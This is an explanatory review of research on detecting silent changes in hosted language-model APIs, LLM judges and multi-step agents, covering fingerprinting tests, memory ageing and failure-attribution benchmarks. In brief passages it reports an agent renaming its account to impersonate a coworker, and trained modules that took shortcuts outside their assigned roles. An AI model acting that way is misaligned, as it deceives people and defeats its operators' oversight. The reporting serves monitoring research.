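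The same idea can be used to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The test compares the reseller's answers with those from an official source for each prompt, then combines the results into a single p-value. Five prompts and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per check.

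Users can also estimate from the frequencies how often a reseller substitutes another model. Suppose the real model chooses 7 in 60% of its answers and the cheaper one in 10%. If 7 appears in 45% of the reseller's answers, then 30% of those answers probably come from the cheaper model, because 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. This assumes that the reseller treats test requests like any others. A reseller that recognised the test could send those requests to the real model and the rest to the cheaper one.

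A different system prompt or sampling setting can shift the frequencies even when the reseller is using the right model. Miao and colleagues found that such changes alone could cause a model to fail the test, with large differences between models. A failure therefore shows that the reseller's service behaves differently from the official one, but does not prove fraud. If the original provider changes the model, the official service and an honest reseller will change together, so comparing their current answers will not reveal the change. Detecting it requires answers saved beforehand.

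### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These logarithms are much more informative than the chosen token alone, because a small update may shift all the probabilities slightly without changing which token is most likely.

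Chauvin and colleagues use this in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The numbers vary a little even when the provider has changed nothing, because the service processes each request together with other customers' requests and may use different chips each time. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the results for each token. Their statistic is the average gap between two periods:

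S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(new) − a_i(old)|

Here a_i is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and average −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 this week, S is 0.2. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers recalculate S for random splits of the pooled replies, as in the maximum mean discrepancy test.

They tested the method on five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 58 altered versions of each. The alterations ranged from one step of extra training to the removal of all the weights. In the table, AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

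| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the evidence that one is more accurate overall is not very strong. The difference in cost is enormous, though, and the log probabilities were clearly more sensitive to some small changes. They reliably detected the random or selective removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of about one in 16 and the comparison of answers about half.

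The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A one-token test could also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a new setting that makes answers shorter.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on 189 endpoints from 10 providers, sending each one a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The high threshold should prevent most false alarms, but it also misses small changes. It could miss a slow rollout too, because each day's replies would be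 much like the previous day's.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts one of these models can still quantise it, add instructions or alter the software that runs it, even though the weights are public. The proportion also partly reflects which endpoints the researchers watched. Only 37 of the 189 endpoints belonged to OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly offer closed models and probably accounted for most of the closed endpoints in the study. The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

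No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count is good evidence that services often change without explanation, but the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. At least two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the provider may have made only one change in each case.

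The study contains no evidence that the 37 changes made the models worse. In one case, the names of the top tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text. The Codex team found a similar example when it compared the exact text reaching its model over several months. A software update had added two blank lines to each request, and further analysis showed no effect on performance. A sensitive enough monitor might flag either change.

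### Prompts with two equally likely answers

The same four researchers and two new colleagues have since developed a test that needs no log probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how much randomness enters the choice of token. If the model gives token i a score of z_i, its probability is

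p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose two tokens both have a score of 5.00 and all others are far behind. Each has a 50% chance of being chosen at any temperature. An update then raises the first token's score to 5.02. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 50.5%, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.005, its chance rises to 98%, and a handful of answers is enough.

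For two leading tokens, the researchers' measure of how easy a small change is to detect reduces to

p(1 − p)δ² / T²

where p is the probability of the first token and δ is the change in the gap between the two scores. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is a quarter, and the measure grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks even faster than T², and the measure falls to zero. In that case the model gives the same answer before and after a small update, so the prompt is useless for this test.

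Exact ties are fairly common in practice because computers round numbers and because of the small variations between requests described above, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, though some of these endpoints required extra tokens for the model to reason before it answered.

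The monitoring test compares a baseline of 50 answers to each of five border inputs with three new answers to each, collected later. Because two answers to a border input are about equally likely, three new answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time, and a test on one input would cause many false alarms. This would happen on all five inputs at once in only about one in a thousand checks, so the test averages the difference from the baseline over the five.

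In laboratory trials on nine open-weight models, this test reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best existing method that uses only the text of the answers reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explained one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. This confirms that the method can work on real services, but with only one of the eight changes confirmed, its false-alarm rate remains uncertain. The researchers mostly chose inexpensive models, so the result may not apply to the leading ones.

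Cheap monitors like these would probably have missed much of what went wrong at Anthropic in 2025. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly test would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. The border-input study counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which would exclude a short outage. A one-letter prompt would not have triggered the 2026 bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because there would have been no earlier reasoning to delete. These methods are best at detecting changes that apply to every request, such as new weights.

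### From a change to a decline

Chauvin and colleagues recommend their log-probability test as a first step for deciding when to investigate further. A customer could run it every hour and, after an alarm, give the model a larger set of tasks from its own product. If the customer has saved the old answers, it can compare them with the new ones on the same tasks, as in the retraining comparison described earlier. The model may have improved, got worse on only one kind of task, or not changed in any important way. Because the model can also get worse without setting off an alarm, the customer should run the larger test from time to time anyway.

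Tasks with a clear right answer, such as code that must pass certain tests, are easy to score. Having people judge the quality of summaries, advice or conversation is slow and expensive, so many companies use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs. The judge is usually a hosted model as well, and its provider may update it. An update that makes the judge stricter will lower scores even though the product is as good as before, while one that makes it more lenient can hide a real decline.

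### Using human scores to check the judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of old outputs, called *anchors*. During monitoring, the current judge regularly scores a randomly chosen anchor again. The outputs and the human scores never change, so if the judge starts to disagree with the human scores more or less than it used to, it must have changed. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, because the product doesn't write new answers for them.

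With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Li measures the gap as

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

so that g is 0.5 when they agree. Two monitors then run side by side. One watches the product's scores for a fall. The other uses an e-process, the betting method described earlier, to test whether the average gap has moved from its starting value g₀. For a judge that has become stricter, each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

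1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the stake. A second bet with the opposite sign covers a judge that has become more lenient. With five scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, there are ten bets in all. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, the monitor waits until one of them has turned $1 into $100.

Suppose the judge used to agree with the humans on average but now scores everything 0.15 lower, so g falls from 0.5 to 0.425. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.075, and about 64 anchors trigger an alarm. If the judge scores one anchor for every five new outputs, the alarm comes after about 320 new outputs. Real scores vary from one anchor to the next, which would usually delay the alarm.

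A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product monitor may raise an alarm before the anchors do. Li therefore adds a waiting period, the *guard window*, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *None*, if neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- *Judge*, if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor, or within the guard window after it.
- *System*, if the product monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not do so before the window ends.

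With a window of 300 outputs, a team that gets a product alarm at output 700 waits until output 1,000 before attributing the alarm to the product. A longer window prevents more false attributions but delays the response to a real decline.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human scores, one of answers from AI assistants and the other of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300, and used 200 anchors. To imitate a version update, Li replaced the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. In another test, Li kept the same judge but prompted it to score more strictly.

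| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Decline in the product attributed to the product | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |
| False alarms from the anchors when nothing changed | 3% of runs | 3% of runs |
| False alarms from a rolling z-test when nothing changed | 75% of runs | 67% of runs |

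The last row shows how repeated testing tends to produce false alarms. A z-test checks whether an average differs from its baseline by more than chance would explain. Li ran one at the 5% level on a moving window of recent anchor scores after every new score, which Li describes as the industry default. It detected real changes quickly, but in 16 of 60 runs on the assistant answers it raised an alarm before the change took place. A Page-Hinkley test with a carefully chosen threshold kept false alarms to 8% on the same data, but it detected the new judge version only 8% of the time.

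When the judge version changed, the method never identified the product as the cause. This was a weak test, because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test, since it lowered the product's scores. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 91 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. With a window of 300, it did so in 110.

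In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs because the product's scores are unreliable once the judge has changed. The verdict is reasonable as a warning, but a team that took it to mean the product was fine would miss a real decline. After this verdict, the team should have people score a random sample of recent outputs, or set a new baseline for the judge and measure the product again.

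The method is much less reliable with few anchors. When Li used 50 anchors and the judge scored one for every 20 outputs, the method detected the new version in only 7% of runs. In a separate test with a large artificial change in the judge and a short guard window, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers with the smaller set, and in none with the full set. A team that can't afford enough anchors may therefore be better off treating every alarm as unexplained until people have looked at some outputs. The full version cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output, not counting the human scoring.

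These results come from a single author, who used two datasets and simulated the changes by rescoring stored outputs, so the method still needs to be tested on a working product. It also combines all topics in one set of anchors, which makes it slower to detect a change in how the judge scores just one topic, such as computer code.

Anchors can also go out of date. If a company decides that good answers should now be shorter, the old human scores reflect the wrong standard, and a judge with updated instructions will appear to have drifted. Li suggests having people score the anchors again from time to time.

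A judge can become less accurate without changing. If the product starts to write in a new style that the judge scores too low, the product's scores will fall while the old anchors' scores stay the same, and the method will wrongly indicate that the product got worse. Adding some recent outputs to the anchors, with new human scores and a new baseline, would help to reveal this.

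## Why is drift hard to locate in a multi-step agentic chain?

An *agentic chain* is a sequence of model calls, tool calls and memory operations in which each step acts on the results of earlier ones. If a chain that used to complete 82% of its tasks now completes 78%, something has probably changed, but the cause could be any step or the way the steps interact. Studying one failed run rarely identifies the cause, because the chain sometimes failed before the change too. *Drift localisation* means finding the component whose change lowered the success rate across many runs.

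### Following one change through a chain

Suppose a shop's agent handles refund requests in five steps. It plans what it needs to know, retrieves the relevant policy, calls a tool to look up the order, writes a reply, and checks the reply against the policy. The retrieval step compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an incident in which a scheduled job switched to a new embedding model for a company's documents but kept the old one for queries. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant. The system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user's complaint prompted an investigation.

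If this happened to the shop, the search might return the policy for gift cards instead of the one for shoes. The agent would then request the wrong details from the order tool and write a polite reply with the wrong deadline. The checking step would compare the reply with the same wrong policy and approve it. Simple monitors would show that retrieval was as fast as before and returned as many documents, while the tool calls and replies looked unusual. The alarms would flag the tool call and the writing step, though neither had changed.

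Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 53 of which are anonymised and come from a few organisations. The collection is more useful for examples like this one than for estimating how common each fault is.

### What final results can reveal

Suppose a chain has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that they succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% of runs. The table shows two ways this figure could fall to 77.7%. The last two columns give the number of runs needed before and after the change for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

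| Change | Final success | Runs needed, testing one affected step | Runs needed, testing final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step falls to 94% | 77.7% | about 210 | about 1,500 |
| Every step falls to about 98.74% | 77.7% | about 27,000 | about 1,500 |

The final success rate is the same in both cases, so data on final results alone cannot distinguish them. When only one step has changed, testing that step reveals the drift much faster than testing the whole chain, because the step's failure rate increases sixfold while the chain's rises only from 18.2% to 22.3%.

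But the operator doesn't know in advance which step to test. Testing all 20 at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction described earlier lowers the level for each step to 0.25%, which raises the number of runs needed from 210 to about 400. Someone then has to judge whether each of the 8,000 steps in those runs succeeded, whereas testing the final results takes only 1,500 judgements. If every step has become slightly worse, the step tests will probably detect nothing.

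### Alarms spread downstream

In a real chain, each step's output is the next step's input, so drift in one component causes data drift in the next. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied agents' runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier errors, typically in reasoning or planning. A monitor that counts errors at each step would therefore count many that were caused by earlier ones.

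The symptom can appear long after the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean a fault at step 9 and a visible symptom more than 30 steps later. These positions are approximate because a language model annotated the runs.

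Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A monitor could easily detect the waiting, but the mistakes that led to it came much earlier.

A downstream error can look correct at the step where it occurs. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of an agent that selects the wrong customer account and then looks up the account's owner. The lookup works properly, but it returns the wrong person because it was given the wrong account.

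The earliest step with an alarm is a reasonable first guess for where the drift began, except when the step that changed has a weak monitor, as in the shop's retrieval step, or when the agent goes back and forth between steps. For example, a bad search result can lead to a revised plan, which leads to another search, so planning and searching are each upstream of the other.

### Later steps repair or hide errors

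Many errors never reach the final result. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to find local errors in 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems. At least one error occurred in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The agents corrected or worked around 72.2% of the nontrivial errors and carried the rest forward.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents on computer and web tasks recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. In 172 of these cases, the agent showed no visible sign of having recognised the error. Rahman and colleagues report a lower figure, with agents solving the task in only 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. The two figures measure different things, because Duan and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered if it got past that particular problem, even if it later failed the task.

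Repairs weaken the link between a component's error rate and the final result. If retrieval errors are the shop's only problem and the checking step catches and repairs some of them, those errors won't show up in the final result.

| Runs with a retrieval error | Share of errors caught | Runs with a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 10% | 85% | 1.5% |

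Either worse retrieval or worse checking can cause the same doubling in wrong replies. In the last row, retrieval is twice as unreliable, but a better checker hides the decline. If the checker later returned to its old standard, wrong replies would double, and the team would probably blame the checker.

Agents can also fail to use information in the chain that would let them repair an error. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

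### Agents take different routes

An ordinary data pipeline performs the same steps in the same order, so its operator can compare step 7 this month with step 7 last month. An agent's step 7 may be a search in one run and a written reply in the next. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent given the same task twice may call entirely different tools. Small differences in what the tools return can change the agent's later steps even if the model itself makes no random choices.

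Huang and colleagues measured the effect of chance by restarting failed runs from the point of a local error without repairing anything. On one set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs then succeeded. Comparing one good run with one bad run of that system would therefore reveal very little about drift.

Grouping steps by type instead of position helps, but it introduces a selection problem. If an update leads the planner to answer most easy questions from its own knowledge, more of the queries that reach the search tool are hard ones. The tool's success rate then falls even though the tool hasn't changed, as in the earlier two-group example.

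*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the order in which an agent calls its tools is much more consistent than the *arguments*, the details it passes to each tool. If so, the order would make a steadier baseline, but a monitor that tracked only the order would miss an agent that called the right tool with the wrong date.

*GraphACM* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It runs the same task several times, merges equivalent situations, and compares only the actions that the agent took from the same situation. The method measures an agent's consistency, but a team could use the same matching to compare behaviour before and after a suspected change. Matching leaves fewer cases to compare, and any situations that arise only after the change have no baseline. The same lack of overlap limits Cai and colleagues' decomposition.

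### Few labels and scattered records

A customer may complain about a wrong refund, but nobody outside the company will report a poor plan, and several plans may be equally good. Labeling intermediate steps therefore usually requires experts to read the *trace*, the record of every step's inputs, outputs and tool results.

Finding the first mistake in a run is slow work. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently look for it in each run and a third resolve disagreements. Programming runs averaged 28 steps, and some runs had as many as 200. The annotators had to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, since a sensible step can still turn out badly. Their agreement on the first mistake's location was good but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

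The records may also be incomplete. A company might buy its model, search service and tools from different suppliers, each of which keeps its own logs. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that information can disappear between stages even when every component reports success. Detecting this requires records of both what one stage sent and what the next received. Hafez and colleagues propose measures of how strongly each message shapes the next, but haven't yet tested whether these detect real faults.

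People can blame the wrong component when they overlook a model provider's part in a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs of one system. In 26 of them, the provider's content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The dataset's human annotators mostly blamed other agents.

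### Fixing one part can make the whole worse

Even perfect records may not trace a failure to a single component. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that wrote captions for images. A detector listed words for what it found in the image, a language model turned them into possible captions, and a reranker chose the final caption. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had suggested the word with a low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence, so all three contributed to the error.

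Nushi and colleagues measured what each component contributed by paying people to correct its output by hand, then running the rest of the system on the corrected version. The table gives the results for 1,000 images.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
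| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but the reverse was true. Correcting the activities seemed to make the captions slightly worse, though a difference of seven images in 1,000 could easily be chance. Individual cases show more clearly how a correction can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". With a corrected list, the language model assigned a low probability to such a bear and produced a caption about a person instead.

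*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger evidence from a system like those self-driving cars might use. One model estimates depth from paired camera images, and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining on the new estimates. The new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

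The score of a pedestrian detector of the same design fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, for a different reason. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved, but the detector's training data included distant pedestrians, for whom the estimates had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the detector scored 34.20 with the new depth model, compared with 30.53 with the old one. The decline came from a change in the depth model but was remedied in the detector's training data, so locating the source of drift doesn't necessarily show where to make the repair.

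Safeguards can have similar side effects. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested agents on artificial business tasks that involved several actions on the same customer, document or event. In 18% of the eligible tasks, the agent started with the right record and later switched to a wrong one. A lock that made the agent keep its first choice prevented these switches. But when the researchers planted a wrong choice at the start, the lock increased the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. If an update made an agent's first choice less accurate, a lock like this could turn a small decline into a large one.

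Language-model agents also depend on the software around the model. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build programming agents. Some saw their agents' behaviour change because the provider had updated the model, even though they hadn't changed their own code, prompts or tools. One said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve". Others found that workarounds for an older model's weaknesses limited a stronger one. Testing the model or the workaround separately would reveal no fault, because the model has improved and the workaround hasn't changed. These are the builders' own accounts, mostly from large technology companies, so they don't show how often this happens.

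### Memory that ages

An agent can get worse even if its model and code stay the same, because what it has stored from earlier sessions keeps changing. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure this. It simulates a long series of conversations, plants facts in them and tests the agent at intervals. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

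- *Compression*: the agent loses details when it summarises or rewrites its memory.
- *Interference*: a fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
- *Revision*: a fact has changed, but the agent gives the old version.
- *Maintenance*: an event such as replacing the model that writes the memory causes the loss of stored facts.

The main tests covered 50 sessions and ten memory systems. The table shows results for four of those systems with GPT-6 Luna. The last column shows the additional loss when another model took over at session 30.

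| Memory system | Facts lost (compression) | Fall in accuracy on stored facts (interference) | Changed facts answered with an old version (revision) | Extra facts lost after model change (maintenance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Repeated summaries | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
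| MemoryOS, which extracts and stores items | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |

No system was best on every measure. Systems that kept everything tended to return outdated facts, while those that rewrote their memory tended to lose facts that had never changed.

A better model improved only the steps that the model itself performed. Self-managed notes lost 76% of the facts with the older GPT-4o mini and 9% with GPT-6 Luna. When the agent searched the raw conversations instead, interference lowered scores by 37 points with either model, because the search often failed to retrieve the right passage. Switching to a newer model could also do harm. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a regularly consolidated memory from Haiku 4.5, the agent lost a further 64% of the stored facts.

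Such losses are hard to notice from the agent's replies. As similar entries accumulated, the agent that searched raw conversations rarely replied that it didn't know and increasingly gave someone else's value. The test may exaggerate this because the agent was asked for only a value, which discourages expressing doubt.

Zhu and colleagues find the stage responsible by replacing parts of the memory process with perfect substitutes. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly by itself, 80% when it receives the right items from its own memory, and 95% when it receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. Retrieval then accounts for 30 points of the loss, writing to memory for 15, and the model's use of the information for 5. This works because the benchmark's creators planted the facts and know where they are. A company with real conversations would first have to find the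 relevant passages itself.

Some of the checks described earlier also miss ageing. A model with unchanged weights will pass when a customer replays saved prompts. So will a new test agent with an empty memory, even when an agent with a year of stored conversations fails. Agents that run the same software for different users accumulate different memories, so one user's agent is a poor baseline for another's.

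### Components that take over each other's work

Training can change what a component does without changing its name or its place in the chain. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this *role drift*, which involves new weights, unlike memory ageing. They trained two systems with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

In one system, a model called the reader had to answer questions from a retrieved passage. To test whether it did, Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. The reader gave the new passage's answer 86% of the time before training but only 54% after. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored 50.6%. The system's overall accuracy had still improved, because the reader had learned to rely on its own memory.

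In the other system, one model split a question into smaller ones for a second, much weaker model to answer. With training, the share of these smaller questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the first model to its assigned role, 86% of the improvement in accuracy disappeared. They had chosen a weak second model partly to encourage this shortcut, and all the models were small, so the effect may be weaker in commercial systems.

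Role drift can mislead anyone looking for a fault. Suppose a company updates its documents but the system's answers are still out of date. Engineers would probably suspect the search first, but it may be returning the new documents to a reader that ignores them. A broken search might also cause no visible problem until someone asked a question that the reader couldn't answer from memory. Swapping the passage, as Cao and colleagues did, would show whether the reader still depends on the search results.

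## How well do current methods locate the faulty step?

Failure attribution means finding the agent and step responsible for a single failed run, while drift localisation means finding the component that caused a decline across many runs. If the success rate of the shop's refund agent falls from 82% to 78%, about 18 of every 22 failures would have happened without the drift, so the cause of any one failure is usually unrelated to it. Most benchmarks test only failure attribution, where methods have improved a lot since 2025. There is much less evidence on how well drift localisation works.

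### What counts as the faulty step?

Much of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A step is a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ_t be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. Step t is decisive if

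Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0

Several steps can meet this condition, so the earliest one counts as the faulty step. In the shop example, correcting either the search that returned the wrong policy or the final reply would have made the run succeed. The search came first, so it is the faulty step.

Annotators usually have to imagine how the run would have gone if the faulty step had been corrected, so their labels are partly a matter of judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes on each, and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

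### The first benchmark

Those 184 failures make up Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025. They come from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-crafted team of five agents whose runs have up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the faulty step. It read the whole log at once, judged each step in order until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages their results over both kinds of system, and over runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

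| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best method for identifying the faulty agent was right 53.5% of the time, while a different method did best at identifying the faulty step, with 14.2% accuracy. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it identified the faulty step slightly less often than random guessing would. Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and on runs of more than 90 steps all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps.

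An approximate location can still be useful to an engineer. Given the whole log, GPT-4o picked a step within five steps of the faulty one in 43% of the hand-crafted system's runs.

### Complete traces and replay

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that the missing information makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems that includes the instructions, inputs and tool results for every step.

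The researchers' best method for reading these traces used an agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the system description, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Complete traces therefore improved step accuracy by 76% in relative terms, but agent accuracy by only 22%, probably because an agent's role is often clear from what it writes.

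Chen and colleagues also let the method rerun the system from a suspected step to check its guess. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, with the method identifying the faulty step in six more of the 220 cases. All of these scores come from tests in which the method received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1% from the trace alone and 27.6% with reruns. Operators investigating live failures will often not have the correct answer.

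Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because the benchmarks define the faulty step differently. If a writing agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Zhang and colleagues attribute the decisive error to the writer, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to the checker because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. Recording both steps would be best for locating drift, since either a less accurate writer or a weaker checker could have caused the decline.

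### Results by October 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on the full Who&When dataset among the results considered here, at 52.7%. Its method uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step relied on. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and chooses among them. With the model GLM-5.2, it also named the right agent 72.3% of the time.

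In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. A second agent overlooked one of the films at step 16 while comparing two rankings, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the faulty step, because the table already contained the overlooked film.

DeFA did much better on text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 80.3% accuracy for the step and 85.4% for the agent. But the benchmark's creators inserted the errors in these runs, and such errors seem easier to find. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole log, its step accuracy was 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. The lower scores on Who&When are probably a better guide to performance on natural failures.

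Newer models also do well with plain prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on parts of Who&When. The table gives step accuracy for the best model on each kind of run and for SOAP, a method that uses a small open-weight model.

| Method and model | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-crafted system |
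|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompts, Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Weighting the two kinds of run by their shares of the full dataset gives GPT-5.6 Terra an average of about 47%, not far below DeFA's 52.7%. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better models rather than better methods. The comparison is rough because the test sets were small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply about 63 and 28 runs, so Opus 4.8's 39.3% represents 11 correct answers.

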